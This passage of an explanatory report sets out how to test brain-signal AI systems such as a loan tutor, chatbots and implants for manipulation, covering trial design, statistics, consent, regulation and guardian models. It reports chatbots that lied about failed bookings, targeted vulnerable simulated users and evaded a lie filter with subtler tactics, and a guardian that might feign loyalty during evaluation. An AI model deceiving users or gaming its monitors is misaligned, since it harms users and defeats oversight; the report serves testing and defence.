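The simplest remedy is to keep brain signals out of training. The tutor could still use an engagement score to decide when to offer a break, but its developers would train it on quiz results. This removes the direct incentive to raise the score, although a system that tries several responses and keeps the one the decoder scores highest will still sometimes choose a response that the decoder has overrated.

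Developers who do want to train on the signal could penalise the system for changing people's preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) develops this idea for systems that recommend content. In simplified form, the system maximises

reward − *λD*(*u*, *u*_safe)

where *u* is how the user's preferences develop with the system, *u*_safe is a course of development that the developers trust, and *D* measures the difference between them. A larger *λ* makes the penalty stronger.

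The difficult part is choosing *u*_safe. One option is the user's preferences at the start, which the paper calls very crude, since people change their minds for good reasons. A student who learns about late-payment fees ought to become more wary of loans, but this option would penalise the tutor for teaching well. The paper's other option is to estimate how preferences would have changed with no system steering the user, using random recommendations as a stand-in. For a tutor, a standard lesson that covers all the facts would be a better stand-in than a random one.

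*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes instead that the system get no credit for reward it earns by changing a protected part of the world, such as the user's preferences. It compares this with related proposals, including a frozen preference model, which keeps using an earlier estimate of what the user wants. A shopping assistant trained with path-specific objectives would gain nothing by making someone want a more expensive phone. It could still change the person's tastes by accident, because removing the incentive does not prevent the effect.

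Neither remedy would have stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings. The simulated users wanted a ticket both before and after the lie, so there was no change in preferences to penalise. Developers would need to check separately whether the system's statements are true and whether users get what they were promised.

Developers of a brain-reading system also have to measure preferences without using the decoder that supplies the reward. If the tutor has learned to produce signals that the decoder misreads, a penalty based on the same decoder will be wrong too. Asking students what they think of loans before the lesson and again a week later would be slower but much harder for the tutor to fool.

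Better measurement won't settle which changes are acceptable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines how hard it is to choose any standard for a system's success when people's preferences can change, sometimes legitimately. Cora, the fictional patient whose implant treats depression, might want very little before treatment and a great deal after it. Testers who judge the implant by her earlier preferences could count her recovery as harm. But if they use her later preferences, the implant will have helped create the standard they judge it by. Developers should therefore state which preferences they used as the baseline and why, so testers can check whether a different choice would change the result.

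## Running trials with people

Trials with real people are needed to find out whether a system's attempts at manipulation work, because simulated users can show only what it learns to attempt. No trial appears to have measured manipulation by a system acting on brain signals. However, Google DeepMind has run a large manipulation trial on a chatbot, and neurofeedback researchers have long given people convincing feedback unrelated to their own brain activity. Combining the two methods would let testers measure how much a brain signal adds to a system's influence. The main obstacle is finding enough participants, since detecting a small shift takes thousands of people and only about 200 have an implant.

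### What 10,101 people showed about a chatbot

The best existing template is the DeepMind study of March 2026, in which Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The study covered public policy, finance and health. In finance, for example, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, discussed the split with the chatbot for at least five exchanges, and then divided the sum again.

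The researchers randomly assigned people to three conditions. Under explicit steering, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, it had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone. People in the control group read cards that argued for one side.

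The table gives odds ratios against the control group. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means the chatbot did no better than the cards. The first figure in each pair is for explicit steering and the second is for non-explicit steering.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion grew stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
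| Opinion reversed | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Agreed to act, such as by signing a petition | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or risked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Odds ratios can make an effect look bigger than it is. In finance, the odds ratio was 3.05, but 62 percent of people who used the chatbot reversed their opinion, compared with 35 percent of those who read the cards. The effect on real money was smaller. In the chatbot group, 60 percent invested some of their bonus, compared with 52 percent in the card group. In health, the chatbot made little difference on most measures.

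In the policy conversations, a second language model checked the chatbot's replies for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. It flagged at least one in 30.3 percent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. Yet the two conditions did not differ reliably in how many people changed their opinions or acted on them. How often the chatbot used manipulative tactics was therefore a poor guide to how much it influenced people, so testers have to measure both.

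Conversations in which the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt tended to be less successful, while those in which it attacked an out-group tended to be more successful. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The model that counted the tactics was also unreliable on hard cases, where it agreed with human labels 57 percent of the time.

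Counting manipulative tactics would work even less well for a brain-reading system, because it could manipulate someone through timing alone. The log therefore has to record the decoded brain state alongside each message.

The study's main weakness as a model for testing neural systems is its control group, which read cards instead of talking to a chatbot. The two activities differ in many ways, and the odds ratios don't separate manipulation from honest persuasion. To measure what brain signals add, testers need a control group that uses the same chatbot without giving it brain signals.

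### Real signals, sham signals and no signals

A trial with three arms would provide that control.

| Arm | What the participant does | What the system uses |
|---|---|---|
| Real signals | Wears a headset and talks to the chatbot | The participant's words and brain signals |
| Sham condition | Wears a headset and talks to the chatbot | The participant's words and someone else's recorded brain signals |
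| No signals | Talks to the chatbot without a headset | The participant's words |

Suppose an assistant favours an insurance policy that pays the assistant's owner a commission. If 50 percent of people choose that policy with no headset, 54 percent in the sham condition and 60 percent with real signals, the headset itself accounts for four percentage points and the person's own signals for another six.

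The headset itself could have an effect because people may trust advice more if they think a machine understands them. *Empirical neuroenchantment* describes a precedent for a sham device, in which researchers told 58 students that a mock scanner, built from medical scrap and an old hair-dryer dome, could read their thoughts.

Replaying someone else's signals is established practice in neurofeedback. *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy for adults* pairs each control participant with an earlier participant and shows them that person's feedback. Both groups therefore see the same amount of apparent success, which can itself raise motivation and expectations. Replaying another user's signals to a chatbot would keep the number and size of its adaptations similar, but they would no longer depend on the current user's state.

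The recordings used for the sham signals should come from people outside the trial. *Neurofeedback-Linked Suppression of Cortical β Bursts Speeds Up Movement Initiation* explains that replaying recordings from the real-feedback group would mean testing that group first, so researchers could not hide who was in which group from everyone. Group assignment also can't be hidden in the arm with no headset, so the main comparison should be between real and sham signals.

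Replacing all the signals from someone who speaks through an implant would stop them from speaking through it. Testers should leave the user's commands intact and send sham signals only to the part of the system that estimates the user's state or adapts its suggestions.

Sham conditions are less common than they should be. In *EEG-Based Neurofeedback in Athletes and Non-Athletes*, a review published in November 2025, only 29 percent of studies used plausible feedback that did not respond to the participant, and 6 percent used feedback completely disconnected from the participant's body. A reporting checklist reproduced in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of EEG neurofeedback* includes registering the plan in advance, justifying the sample size, and checking whether participants and experimenters stayed unaware of the group assignments. Testers can check this by asking everyone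 to guess the assignments at the end.

It also helps to include a version of the system that developers have built to steer people in a harmless choice, such as which film to watch. If the trial cannot detect that version's influence, failing to detect any in the real product is little evidence that the product has none.

### Choosing the outcomes

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Choices | Decisions with small real stakes, such as how to use a bonus |
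| Preferences | The same ratings before the session, just after it, and a week later without the device |
| Awareness of influence | An open question, then direct questions, then a guess at the arm |
| Sense of agency | A question about control, and a timing measure where one fits |
| Endorsement | Whether people keep their choice after learning how the system influenced it |

Testers need to measure choices as well as opinions because people may change their opinion without acting on it, as many did in the finance task. They should also decide in advance what counts as a change. Akbulut and colleagues counted an opinion as stronger only if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80 on a scale that ends at 100. Setting a rule like this in advance prevents testers from picking a convenient threshold later, but the rule leaves out small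 shifts, so they should report the raw ratings too.

### Why feeling in control is weak evidence

People can feel in control of a system that isn't responding to their brain signals, so a user's sense of agency is not enough to show that they are in control. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, asked 15 people to move a cursor by imagining that they were clasping one hand. The cursor moved at random on some trials, and people said they had felt in control on 39 percent of these, although individuals varied widely.

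Participants' answers depended mainly on whether the cursor went where they were trying to send it. After the researchers accounted for this, the decoder's performance explained only 0.07 percent of the remaining variation.

Users can feel more in control when the system adds successes they did not cause. *Mine Works Better* describes an experiment with a robotic avatar in which the system added some movements that users had not triggered. The apparent success rate rose from 80 to 90 percent, and the average agency rating rose from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7.

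Low ratings are also hard to interpret, because they may only reflect a poor decoder. In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021), people controlled a robotic hand through EEG, and those with less control felt less agency. Seven users of a consumer headset in *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* reported only partial or low control, and one wondered whether the computer had sometimes acted by itself.

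Testers should compare each agency rating with a log of what caused the action. High ratings for actions that the system started would be a warning sign, because users would be unlikely to object to those actions.

Richter points out that a patient asked about "autonomy" may take it to mean independence, while the researcher means self-determination. A question about a specific event, such as "Had you decided what to say before you saw the suggestions?", leaves less room for confusion.

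Researchers can also measure agency without asking people about it. People tend to judge the gap between a voluntary action and its result as shorter than it really is, an effect called intentional binding. Caspar's participants estimated the delay between the robotic hand pressing a key and a tone that followed 100, 500 or 900 milliseconds later. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* describes a related test. The implant user whose muscles were moved by a stimulator watched a clock and reported when each movement began. His reported times were about 498 milliseconds too early when he had triggered the movement, and about 384 milliseconds too early when it was triggered at random.

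Timing measures of agency can disagree with people's own judgments. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied people who gave instructions to a computer. The timing measure indicated a feeling of agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome. Yet people judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and their instruction was specific.

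Someone who asks an assistant to buy insurance might accept responsibility for a purchase that never felt like their own. Timing measures use short intervals, so they suit a cursor or robotic hand better than a message that takes a minute to write. For messages, testers will have to rely mainly on participants' answers to questions and on the log.

### People who notice and say nothing

Many products will depend on users to reject suggestions they did not want. Experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another, suggest that this safeguard is weak. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first of these experiments. Participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other one. Participants failed to detect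 87 percent of the swaps at the time, and some explained their choice by describing features that only the rejected face had.

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in choice blindness experiments may come to like the rejected option more. A system that occasionally swapped a user's selection could therefore change the user's preferences as well as the message.

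However, many of these people may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which eight times showed each person the photograph they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. Participants reported 56 percent of the swaps at the time and identified 84 percent after the researchers revealed the trick. They rarely mistook a genuine trial for a swap. Their pupils also widened after swaps, including those they had not reported at the time.

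Ten of the 41 participants never reported a swap during the experiment, and nine of those ten said they had thought the swaps were part of it. People who reported only some of the swaps often said they must have pressed the wrong key. Users of an unreliable decoder would have even more reason to blame themselves.

The results were less reassuring in a second experiment, in which 23 people saw black-and-white faces. They did not report 26 percent of the swaps, either at the time or afterwards, and were less likely to report a swap when the two faces were similarly attractive. Two suggested replies that differ by one word may be just as easy to confuse.

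In a product trial, testers could deliberately swap some of what users mean to say for something else, using made-up recipients so that no wrong message reaches a real person. They would count how many swaps users report immediately, how many they mention when asked an open question, and how many they identify after being told about the swaps. Users who notice a swap but don't report it may need only an easy way to object, while those who never notice need a different safeguard.

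One or two swaps per person is enough, because people become suspicious as swaps are repeated. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, detection rose from 35 percent for the first swap to 47 percent for the third. Only 24 percent of Grassi's participants reported the first swap. If a product steered people only rarely, most users would not be expecting it.

### Asking people to choose again

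Testers cannot tell whether an influence was manipulative just from whether people noticed it. Someone may notice a nudge and welcome it, or miss one that led them to a choice they would defend. Testers can learn more by showing people what the system changed and which options it left out, then giving them a real chance to choose again. For the loan tutor, they would teach the missing lesson on late-payment fees and ask students whether they still wanted the same loan.

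Some people will change their minds in any trial, so testers should compare the arms. If 20 percent of people in the real-signal arm and 8 percent in the sham arm reverse their choice, the useful figure is the 12-point difference. Everyone should receive the same neutral explanation, because a person who is told "you were manipulated" may abandon a good choice. The explanation should preferably come from someone who does not know which arm they were in.

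The reversal rate is a proposed measure, and a low rate alone is not enough to show that a system does not manipulate people. In the choice blindness experiments, people readily gave reasons for choices they had not made, and they might defend a steered choice just as readily.

### How many people a trial needs

If researchers pick at random which of two options the system will favour for each person, and the system has no influence, people will choose the favoured option half the time on average, whatever their tastes.

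The size of the trial then depends on the smallest shift it has to detect. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, called the significance level, and aim for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, called power. If each person makes one choice, the number needed in each arm is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

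where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the proportions choosing the favoured option in the two arms, and 7.85 comes from the two conventions.

| Shift to detect | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 50% to 53% | About 4,350 |
| 50% to 55% | About 1,560 |
| 50% to 60% | About 385 |

Even the DeepMind study had only 1,000 to 1,200 people in each condition within a domain, enough to detect a shift of about six percentage points from 50 percent. Fitting thousands of people with EEG caps would be far harder than recruiting them online. If testers treat all three comparisons between arms as equally important, they need about a third more people to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5 percent.

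A smaller trial can ask each person to make many choices under both real and sham conditions. *Neurofeedback and attention modulate somatosensory alpha oscillations but not pain perception* tested the same people with real and sham feedback in separate sessions, with matching instructions. Testers should randomise the order and leave time between sessions. If the real system's influence lasts, people who use it first will still be affected during the sham session, and the comparison will understate that influence.

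If twenty implant users, about a tenth of everyone with an implant, each made 200 choices per condition, the trial would have 4,000 choices per condition. That is enough to detect a shift of about three percentage points if every choice is independent and the system affects everyone equally. However, some people will be more susceptible than others. The table shows the smallest detectable shift for a uniform effect and for one that varies between people with a standard deviation of ten percentage points.

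| Trial | Uniform effect | Varying effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people, 200 choices per condition | 3.1 points | 7.0 points |
| 20 people, 1,000 choices per condition | 1.4 points | 6.4 points |
| 100 people, 40 choices per condition | 3.1 points | 4.2 points |

When the effect varies from person to person, asking the same 20 people five times as many questions hardly improves a trial's ability to detect it. Recruiting 100 people helps much more, even with the same total number of choices. Testers of headsets should therefore spend their budget on more participants. Testers of implants often can't recruit more people, so they should state the smallest shift in choices their trial could have detected.

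The participants also need to resemble the intended users. In the DeepMind study, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries showed reliable differences. Trial results from healthy students may likewise not apply to people with paralysis.

### Finding the few who are vulnerable

An average can hide serious harm to a small group. The chatbots described earlier, for example, learned to exploit 2 percent of simulated users. If 2 percent of real users are vulnerable, the chance that a random sample of 20 includes none of them is 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent. Testers need a sample of 149 for a 95 percent chance of including at least one vulnerable user.

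A trial can include vulnerable people and still miss the system's effect on them. If 2% of users are vulnerable, and the system shifts their choices by 50 percentage points and nobody else's, the average shift is one point. A trial with one choice per person would need about 39,000 people in each arm to detect that.

If each person makes many choices, testers can look for an effect in each person separately. With 200 choices per condition, a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 14 percentage points in one person, and would almost certainly detect a shift of 50 points. But at the 5 percent significance level, about seven of 149 people would show a significant shift by chance even if the system influenced no one. Testers should therefore invite everyone who shows a significant shift back for a second round, and count only the effects that recur.

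Testers can also recruit people who seem more vulnerable to manipulation, such as those who tire easily or feel anxious about money. This makes the trial more informative, but it exposes these people to a system that may be especially good at exploiting them. Testers should therefore start with simulated users and healthy volunteers, and include vulnerable people only if the earlier results justify it.

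### Consent when the trial has to deceive

If participants know exactly how the system will try to influence them, the trial no longer measures how it would influence people who are unprepared. Akbulut and colleagues used cover stories. They told people in the finance and health tasks that they were testing a new platform, and invented the funds, the food supplements and the organisations asking for donations. Afterwards, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on it. An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the study.

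The researchers thought causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so they limited the stakes to a few dollars or pounds. A trial that uses brain signals should follow the same rule, but its results will then be weak evidence of how people behave when their savings or health are at risk.

Testers can reduce the deception in a trial by telling people beforehand that the study will hide some of its purpose, that the system may try to influence them, and that they will get a full explanation afterwards. The warning may make people more cautious and lower the measured effect, but it affects every group, so the comparison remains fair. Testers should not hide what the device records or any physical risk, since people need to know both to decide whether to take part.

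The explanation at the end of the trial should cover what the system inferred from the person's brain signals, and participants should then be able to have their recordings deleted. Testers also need to check that the explanation worked. If ratings in the real-signal arm are still shifted a week later, participants still have preferences the trial gave them, and testers should contact them again.

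### People who depend on their device

An implant user may feel unable to refuse a trial run by the team that maintains their only means of communication. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) argue that consent should be an ongoing process for people who come to depend on an implant or experience it as part of themselves. They cite Patient R, who lost a seizure-prediction implant against her will and described it as losing "a part of me". They propose asking for consent again at intervals, and treating withdrawal from research and agreement to remove the device as separate decisions.

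The argument is philosophical and does not estimate how many users feel this way, but the proposals adapt well to a manipulation trial. Participants should be able to leave at any time without losing the implant, its ordinary software or their technical support. Someone outside their care team should invite them to take part.

If a language model drafts a user's messages and leans towards agreement, it may help write the "yes" that enrols them in a trial. Testers should therefore take consent through a channel that bypasses the software under test, such as eye movements, or at least turn off the model's suggestions and confirm the answer with questions for which "no" means consent.

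During the trial, the system should never alter messages to doctors, carers or family. Choices about music, films or fictional purchases are safer to test. The user needs a way to switch back to the ordinary system immediately.

### When to stop

Before the trial, testers should write down what would end it. Reasons to stop for one participant could include distress, an unwanted real purchase, or a change in preferences that persists after the explanation. Reasons to stop the whole trial could include serious harm to anyone or an influence clearly larger than the ethics board approved. Testers should not know which arm each participant is in, so an independent person who can see this should decide whether to stop.

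If testers check the results five times during a trial and stop as soon as one passes the 5 percent level, their chance of a false alarm rises to about 14 percent. One standard solution is to require a stricter level, about 1.6 percent, at each of five equally spaced checks. This rule applies to claims that the system influences people. Safety decisions should not wait for it, because pausing a trial unnecessarily is much less serious than continuing to harm someone.

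Testers will sometimes find it hard to tell whether the system caused a change in behaviour. A participant who starts overspending may be responding to the system, a new drug or a change at home. Tu proposes a process for implant safety that involves confirming each new finding, assessing its cause, escalating it and recording the outcome. Testers could use the same process for signs of manipulation, although Tu notes that it still needs testing across several centres.

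### Effects that take months

A single session can miss an influence that builds slowly. Suppose a system shifts people's choices by half a percentage point each week. A one-week trial with one choice per person would need about 157,000 people in each arm to detect the change. After 26 weeks the shift would be 13 percentage points, and about 225 people per arm would be enough.

If 30 percent of participants are likely to drop out, testers have to recruit about 320 people per arm. They should also ask why people left, because those who found the system pushy may leave first, and their absence would make it look less influential than it is.

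Giving patients a sham version for six months would be hard to justify if the real one helped them communicate. Testers could instead give everyone the feature but randomise when each person receives it. Half might get suggested replies in the first month and the rest in the seventh. Each month, everyone would answer the same questions about their views with the suggestions turned off. Differences between the groups before the seventh month would show the feature's influence, because ordinary changes in people's views should affect both groups similarly.

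The software has to stay the same throughout the trial, or testers must record each update and analyse the periods before and after it separately. A decoder that keeps retraining on its user will change even without updates, so testers should save copies of it at intervals. If a participant's preferences shift in the fourth month, testers can then check whether the decoder or its suggestions started to change first.

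## Deciding on release and monitoring afterwards

As of December 2026, no law or official standard appears to require systems that act on brain signals to be tested for manipulation. The European Union bans some harmful manipulation but doesn't specify how to look for it, and most other rules concern privacy or physical safety. Whoever decides whether to release a product therefore has to set the limits for acceptable test results, preferably before seeing any, and keep checking for manipulation after release.

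### What the European ban covers

According to *Playing with the Brain* (Chaudhuri, 2025), Article 5 of the EU's AI Act came into force on 2 February 2025. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans manipulation only when several conditions are met at once. The table pairs each condition with test results that could help show whether a product meets it.

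| Condition in Article 5 | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| The system uses a subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one | Logs of what the system changed when the decoded state changed, and what developers rewarded in training |
| It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision | Facts or options the system left out, and whether people can explain what they agreed to |
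| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | The difference between choices made with real and sham brain signals |
| Someone suffers significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Money lost, effects on health, and debts or contracts that people cannot easily undo |

The ban applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, so a company can break it without intending to. It is less clear how the word "purposefully" applies to a technique that the system learned in training and nobody planned. Testers should show the company's lawyers both the rewards used in training and the behaviour they observed.

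The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, mention BCIs directly. The European Commission's *Recital 29* lists sounds, images and video that people cannot perceive, as well as techniques that people notice but cannot resist. It adds that machine-brain interfaces could make manipulation easier by giving more control over what stimuli a person receives. Electrical stimulation is not on the list, but Bublitz, Kellmeyer and Molnár-Gábor (2025) argue in *Brain stimulation may be a subliminal technique* that it may qualify. The ban could then cover an implant like Cora's if it lifted her mood just before a request to extend her contract.

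The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* discuss the technique, the distortion of behaviour and the harm separately. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the guidelines treat subliminal techniques as covert and able to bypass a person's rational defences. This description fits a chatbot that secretly times its offers to a state decoded from the user's brain signals, even if the user can read every word of each offer.

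The threshold of significant harm leaves a lot of manipulation outside the ban. Taking on an unaffordable debt would probably meet it, but a student who pays one small late fee because the tutor never mentioned it has probably not suffered significant harm. Testers should therefore treat Article 5 as a minimum. *Europe's AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed*, from Bocconi's Institute for European Policymaking, argues more broadly that the EU's digital laws together leave technological intrusion into people's thinking largely uncovered.

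### The nearest thing to a required test

EU rules on medical devices come closer to requiring a test, although they do not mention manipulation. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues explain in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (2025) that the EU has put non-invasive brain stimulators sold for non-medical purposes in its highest risk category. Manufacturers must analyse psychological risks and long-term changes in brain function, and eliminate or reduce them as far as possible. A manufacturer could reasonably compare users' choices with stimulation on and off as part of this analysis, but the rules do not explicitly require it.

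The requirement does not cover devices that only read the brain. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues know of no country with special rules for such devices when they are sold for non-medical use, so only general product safety and liability laws apply. A non-medical EEG headset connected to a chatbot would be one example.

They propose a Mental Impact Assessment, which would test implants for harmful effects on thought and emotion before anyone sells them for non-medical use. It would imitate realistic use and include detailed interviews about users' experience, because ordinary clinical trials can miss subtle changes. Until such an assessment exists, they want a moratorium on selling these implants, along with a ban on implantable consumer devices for children. The tests for manipulation could form part of the assessment. They suggest public funding in return for open results, since large companies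 could afford the assessment more easily than small ones.

### Rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2021 guidance on implanted BCIs for people with paralysis or amputation recommends laboratory tests and ways to design clinical studies. These nonbinding recommendations concern whether the device is safe and works. A company could follow them all without comparing what users say with and without suggested replies.

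Several states have added neural data to their privacy laws, starting with Colorado and California in 2024. According to *Neurotechnology Governance Landscape*, an online map of such rules, Californians can ask a company to delete or correct their neural data and can stop it from selling or sharing the data. These rights would do little against the loan tutor, because it need not share any data. States also define neural data differently. California includes signals from the peripheral nerves, while Connecticut's definition covers only the central nervous system and so could leave out a wristband that reads EMG.

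The MIND Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and recommend how to regulate it. It would not make companies test their products.

The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) favours laws based on what people do with brain data. This approach makes sense for regulating manipulation because the harm comes from how a system uses an estimate of someone's state. A law limited to one kind of sensor could miss a company that made the same estimate from eye movements.

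### UNESCO, the European ethics group and voluntary schemes

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It addresses manipulation more directly than most laws do, but UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance on which countries can base their policies. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, summarises its advice for consumer products:

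- prohibit using neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes
- restrict its use for nudging
- prohibit using neurotechnology for marketing during sleep
- set specific rules for neuromarketing, the use of brain data to design or test marketing

A sleep headband that played adverts at night would clearly go against this advice. One that waited until the wearer was drowsy and then showed a renewal offer might not, because the person would still be awake. A country that turns the advice into law will have to define when sleep begins, or base the rule on reduced alertness.

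A brochure from three of UNESCO's national commissions adds that the Recommendation covers data such as heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements when someone uses them to infer a mental state. It calls for an easy way to opt out of neural sensing in products such as smart earbuds. Testers can check this by opting out and confirming that the product stops collecting the data and stops acting on estimates it has already made.

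*Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (ERA Portal Austria, 2026) lists the five recommendations in the European Group on Ethics' September 2026 statement. They include protecting conclusions drawn from brain data as well as the data itself, and checking how well existing EU rules fit these systems. The list doesn't include a requirement to test for manipulation, but the check of existing rules would be a good opportunity to add one.

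Companies may also be dealing with the wrong regulators for overseeing manipulation. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* describes an October 2026 study of 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. The companies reported dealing with medical device regulators, but almost none had dealt with a data protection authority. Britain's privacy regulator plans to consult on neurodata guidance in early 2027.

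Voluntary schemes do not yet fill the gap. The European Brain Council has designed a Seal of Responsible Neurotechnologies, but its pilot was still to come, according to the International Brain Initiative's *EBC introduces the Seal of Responsible Neurotechnologies*. The seal will be useful evidence about manipulation only if its criteria include measuring manipulation.

### Duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality

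Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that companies handling neural data should be fiduciaries, with a legal duty to act in their users' interests, as doctors and lawyers must for patients and clients. The duty of loyalty would stop a company from putting its own profit or a third party's interests above the user's welfare, and require it to disclose conflicts of interest. The duty of care would require competent design, testing and monitoring, and support for the user's ability to make informed decisions. The duty of confidentiality would require the company to expose as little revealing brain data as possible and share it only with informed consent.

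These duties would cover cases that privacy law misses. The insurance assistant that steered tired users towards policies paying its owner a commission would breach the duty of loyalty even if no brain data left the headset. Mentioning the commission in the terms of service would not remedy the breach, because the assistant would still be putting its owner's interests ahead of the user's.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues drafted a model amendment to California's privacy act that would put the proposal into law. It would require "rigorous testing to prevent manipulative or exploitative AI-driven interactions" and continuous monitoring. Companies would also have to explain substantial decisions that their AI systems make from neural data, so that regulators, auditors and users can judge whose interests those decisions served.

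The amendment does not define "rigorous". A company could run the public tests for flattery and toxic language that failed to detect the chatbot targeting 2 percent of users, then call its testing rigorous. Regulators would need to specify which routes to manipulation a company must test, who chooses the test cases, and how small an effect the tests must be able to detect. The amendment would also apply only to businesses that handle neural data. If an advertiser bought images that another company had designed using a small panel's brain recordings, viewers who never wore a sensor might have no protection.

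### How a guardian model would work

The technical part of the proposal is the guardian model, which could block or redirect the main model's actions. Developers would give the guardian written principles, such as never sharing brain data without consent. Experts in ethics, medicine and law would then rate its decisions in simulated situations, and training would reinforce the decisions they approved. The guardian could also learn from examples of how doctors and lawyers handle sensitive information.

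No experiment appears to have tested a guardian model on a BCI. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on experts' ratings may learn to earn good ratings by appearing loyal during evaluation, then pursue something else in use. Testers can reduce this risk by making scenarios resemble ordinary use, keeping some of them secret from the developers, and comparing the guardian's decisions in testing with its decisions after release.

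The main model may also find manipulative proposals that the guardian misses. If the guardian misses 10 percent of such proposals, and the main model can make five different attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, assuming the misses are independent. Developers should limit repeated attempts and should not train the main model to win the guardian's approval. In the chatbot study, filtering out obvious lies about bookings led the chatbot to learn a subtler tactic.

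A guardian also needs information that does not come from the same decoder. If the decoder wrongly reports that a user has chosen the glass of water, a guardian that relies on it may approve the movement. The guardian needs a record of past actions too, because a tutor could sensibly leave late-payment fees out of one lesson if it plans to return to them. Some medical loops respond in 50 milliseconds, so a guardian there might have to apply simple limits on stimulation immediately and leave a slower model to review the pattern later.

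### When protection becomes a nuisance

A guardian that blocks too much makes the device less useful. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions a day, one of them manipulative, and the guardian catches 90 percent of manipulative actions but wrongly blocks 2 percent of ordinary ones. The guardian would block about 22 ordinary actions for every manipulative one it stopped. Someone who speaks through the device might soon ask to turn the guardian off. Testers should therefore measure wrongful blocks as carefully as missed manipulation.

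Some disagreements between the guardian and the user will not be errors. For example, a user may want to send brain recordings to a company that the guardian flags as untrustworthy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the guardian warn the user and offer a less invasive option. If the user seems confused or under pressure, the guardian would pause and explain, then go ahead once the user showed that they really understood the choice.

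This is sensible for rare and serious decisions, but it lets the guardian judge whether someone understands well enough. That judgement may depend on the same uncertain brain signals that caused the problem. A person with paralysis could face repeated questions that a keyboard user would never have to answer. So the user needs a simple way to appeal to a human, and the log should record how often the guardian delayed a request that the user later confirmed.

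"Best interest" is also hard to define. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that some legal and ethical traditions give more weight to family and community, and people within one culture disagree as well. Testers can still detect many clear violations with a narrower rule that forbids the system from using a decoded state to serve someone else at the expense of a goal the user has stated. Under this rule, the tutor's omission of fees is a violation if the student asked for a fair comparison of loans.

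Even a good guardian depends on the company that runs it, because developers set its rules and may weaken them under financial pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise this risk and want independent reviewers, a committee inside the company that checks products before release, and in some cases a separate trust to hold the brain data. Testers should find out who can change the guardian's instructions and whether anyone outside the company would know.

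### Setting limits for release

A company should decide whether to release each feature separately. If an implant's suggested replies influence its user, the company can leave them switched off and still provide cursor control. The table shows how a company could write down its limits. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has established how much influence is acceptable.

| Test | Illustrative limit | If the product exceeds the limit |
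|---|---|---|
| Learning private facts | In new people, neural data adds at most 5 percentage points to the accuracy of predicting any listed attribute | Remove the information or the feature that uses it |
| Matching the user's intention | Errors favour neither direction by more than three to one | Change the language model or its weight, or ask the user to confirm |
| Training on simulated users | The targeting gap is at most 5 points for every planted clue | Take the neural reward out of training |
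| Trials with people | Real signals shift choices by at most 5 points compared with sham signals | Stop adapting messages to the decoded state |
| Tampering | No disturbance up to an agreed size changes a command about money, consent or stimulation | Repair the weakness and repeat the attack |

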